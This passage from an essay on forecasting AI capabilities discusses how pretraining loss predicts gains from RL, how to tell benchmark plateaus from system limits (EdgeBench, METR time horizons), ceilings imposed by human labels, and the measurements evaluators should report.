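The predictor was pretraining loss, the average imitation penalty on human games that the model had not seen. The outcome was the share of fairly hard puzzles, rated between 1600 and 2400, that the model solved at the first attempt after a given amount of RL. The rank correlation between them ranged from −0.93 to −0.99 and was strongest at the largest amount of RL compute. A correlation of −1 would mean that ranking the models from lowest to highest loss also ranked them from best to worst on the puzzles.

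Models that had seen more games also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Only the 20-million-parameter models had RL runs long enough to estimate a ceiling. Their ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles on an easier mix, and models with a lower loss had higher ceilings. The imitation stage thus affected how well these models could eventually perform with outcome feedback, at least within the range that Shen and colleagues tested. The pattern was similar in mathematics across 14 versions of a billion-parameter language model, saved at different points in pre-training.

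Shen and colleagues' predictions became less accurate outside the range of the data. When they left out a single run and predicted its scores from the others, the typical error was about 2 percentage points. When they left out all the 680-million-parameter models and predicted their scores from the smaller models, it was about 5 points. Leading language models are far larger than 680 million parameters, so a forecaster can use the same method but can't assume the same numbers will hold.

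The study doesn't test whether better demonstrations lead to better results after RL. The models differed in size and in the number of games they had seen, but all learned from the same mix of players, rated from 800 to 3000. A low loss meant that a model predicted those players well, whatever their skill. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable either, because a collection in which everyone repeats the same opening is easy to predict, but a model learns little from it.

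To test whether the teachers' skill is useful for forecasting, researchers could train identical models on equal numbers of games from different rating bands, give each model the same RL, and measure every model's loss on one common set of games. Skill would be a useful predictor if the models' final ranking matched the order of their rating bands, but coverage and variety might matter more if it matched the order of their losses. The Lichess collection already records the ratings, so the experiment needs no new data.

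The kind of data that helps may also change between stages of training. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (2026) reports that earlier experiments favoured large, diverse data in pre-training but a small set of hard, diverse examples in supervised fine-tuning. In RL, the amount of data mattered more than its apparent quality. Good pre-training data could also give a model abilities that tests detected only after later training. A single "data quality" score for a finished model would combine all of these effects.

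Test scores from just before RL are a less reliable guide to the final score than they seem. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that going over the same examples more times can raise a model's score after supervised fine-tuning but reduce its gain from RL, and sometimes lower its final score. Training on short, simple examples had a similar effect. For the Qwen3 models in the study, the score before RL seemed unrelated to the score after it.

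Pass@k may work better. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests using a base model's pass@k as a low-compute test of whether RL will help. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), which is about robots, cites evidence that pass@k at large *k* can predict results after RL better than the score after fine-tuning does. This makes sense because RL can reinforce a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one. The same paper notes that models with similar pretraining losses can perform quite differently after fine-tuning. Loss is therefore best for ranking models that share a design but differ widely in training, and is a poor basis for choosing between two closely matched models.

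### A plateau in the test or in the system

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that scores plotted against log compute often look like a straight line between about 20% and 80%. The cap at 100% makes the full curve S-shaped even if the system keeps improving. Scores can also level off well below 100%. If a test has 90 routine questions and 10 that misprints make unanswerable, a system's score will stop at 90% however capable it becomes.

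To find out what causes a plateau, an evaluator can add harder questions. If the system's score stays flat on the old test but improves on the new questions, the old test caused the plateau. If its score stays flat on both, and stronger systems' scores don't, the limit is probably in the system or its training.

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, shows how hard the two can be to separate. Its 134 tasks each give an AI agent at least 12 hours to improve its work using feedback, without any retraining. The agents' best scores so far, averaged over all tasks, followed an S-curve with a typical error of 0.39 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.72 for a straight line in log time. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours also closely predicted scores for the remaining hours.

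The developers chose tasks that no current agent could max out, so a simple lack of room to improve is a less likely explanation for the plateau. But three other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well, with errors of 0.40, so the data don't establish which one to extend. *EdgeBench* also offers a theory of the curve in which the plateau comes from the tasks, because each has a fixed number of points that an agent can unlock, and progress slows as the locked ones run out.

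Progress on individual tasks looked nothing like the average, with long flat stretches, sudden breakthroughs and some reversals. A forecaster should therefore conclude very little from one system stalling on one task. A plateau within each run also doesn't rule out progress between models. According to *EdgeBench*, agents' learning speed has roughly doubled every three months across frontier models released since September 2025.

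Forecasters can also avoid the cap by measuring systems on an outside scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives an estimate of 4 minutes for GPT-4. Although time has no upper limit, any set of tasks has a longest one, so once a model succeeds at nearly all of them, its time horizon depends mostly on the curve that the evaluators fitted.

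The choice of curve causes the same trouble here as it does in RL. METR's graph shows exponential growth. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted the same kind of data with a model that allows S-shaped growth, and predicted that progress would plateau soon. Its curve matched the existing data more closely than METR's did, but it had more adjustable parameters, and the comparison isn't rigorous, according to the paper. The paper also says that the forecast depends on whether there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models, and a curve fitted to past scores can't predict that.

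### Tests whose answers come from people

A different kind of cap applies when people supply the answer key. If a doctor labels 1,000 scans and gets 900 right, a system that reads every scan correctly will agree with the doctor on 900 of them and score 90%, while a system that copies the doctor, mistakes included, will score 100%. A forecaster who sees the more accurate system stuck at 90% may think it has stopped just short of the human level.

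Checking a sample of the labels shows where such a cap lies. *TamilEOT* (2026) presents a dataset for detecting when a speaker in a Tamil phone call has finished. It compares a sample of the labels with a person's judgement and estimates that 97.1% of the labels are correct. A model could score much above that only by agreeing with the labelling errors. The best model scored 86.1%, so label errors were not yet limiting it. The estimate is rough because it relies on one listener, who heard 197 clips and turned out to be wrong about three of them.

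Sometimes there is no truth independent of human judgment to check against. Cunningham's example is the meaning of a sentence, which is roughly whatever most people take it to mean. A system can still beat people on such a test, but only by being more consistent than they are, or by beating amateurs when experts wrote the answer key. Neither is evidence of ability beyond that of the experts.

When correct answers exist but nobody has recorded them, a forecaster can still use disagreement between people to put an upper limit on their accuracy. Suppose two equally accurate people label the same items and agree on 81% of them. They agree whenever both are right, so both are right on at most 81% of the items. If their errors are independent, each is right at most 90% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If an evaluator can show that a system is right more than 90% of the time, then the system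 is more accurate than the average labeller.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) pursues this idea of judging systems when the true labels are hidden. It reports that some models already outperformed people at recognising the sentiment of a text and at judging whether one statement follows from another. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found no real evidence of superhuman performance on language tests, though it added that nobody could claim the reverse either. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns beating the average labeller, which is Cunningham's weak standard, while the later paper objected to broad claims built on faulty data and unfair comparisons.

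A model can also fail to show an ability because of how a question is worded. Cunningham imagines asking a language model, "Where will Venus be on June the 16th?", and also giving it the start of an astronomer's record for that date to complete. The model is likely to answer the question as a person would, but completing the record means predicting what the astronomer saw, which it could do more accurately if it had picked up a pattern that people missed. An evaluator looking for knowledge that the model's teachers lacked should try both prompts.

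### What an evaluator should report

A headline such as "outperforms experts" leaves out nearly everything a forecaster needs to know. Six measurements would supply most of that information, and each tests a particular hypothesis.

| Measurement | Hypothesis it tests | Evidence against the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Which of Cunningham's four standards the system passes | The system only averages its teachers or selects among them | It beats the best person on each question |
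| Lead over the best teacher at several teacher levels | The lead survives better teachers | It shrinks as they improve, even for models large enough to learn from them |
| Variety of the teachers' errors | Denoising explains the gain | The system clearly beats a vote among its teachers |
| Source of feedback | Feedback on outcomes causes the improvement | More demonstrations produce the same gain for the same compute |
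| Number of attempts allowed | Training expanded what the model can solve | The base model catches up when it gets more attempts |
| Gain per round, as a share of remaining headroom | Improvement continues from round to round | The share falls towards zero |

The vote in the third row is easy to compute when several teachers have answered the same questions. If the teachers average 60% and their vote scores 75%, voting is enough to explain a system score of 74%. If the system scores 90%, it has done something that voting can't, and the evaluator can look for selection, generalisation or an outside source of answers.

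The report should give the number of attempts per problem, the limit on response length and the number of problems, because apparent crossovers can come from a short limit or from chance. It should also state how someone would pick out the right answer among many in practice, since a thousand attempts are much more useful with a proof checker than when a person has to read them all.

Headroom corrects for a test that is running out of room. If *M* is the highest score that a perfect system could get, a round that raises the score from $S_1$ to $S_2$ closes this share of the remaining gap:

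$$h = \frac{S_2 - S_1}{M - S_1}$$

Suppose *M* is 100% and a system's scores over three rounds of training go from 60% to 70%, 77.5% and 83.1%. The gains shrink from 10 points to 5.6, but each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap to *M*, so nothing suggests that the method is becoming less effective. If the scores had gone from 60% to 70%, 73% and 74%, the rounds would have closed 25%, 10% and 4% of the remaining gap, which looks much more like a bounded gain. Strozzi's self-trained model resembles this second case, since the share of the gap it closed on the easy tasks fell from roughly 13% in one round to 4% in the next.

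The right value of *M* is often below 100%. With labels like those in *TamilEOT*, it would be about 97%, and a rise from 90% to 94% would close more than half of the gap instead of 40%. The evaluator should also report the compute spent on each round, because a method that closes a quarter of the gap every round with the same compute has very different prospects from one that needs ten times as much with each new round.
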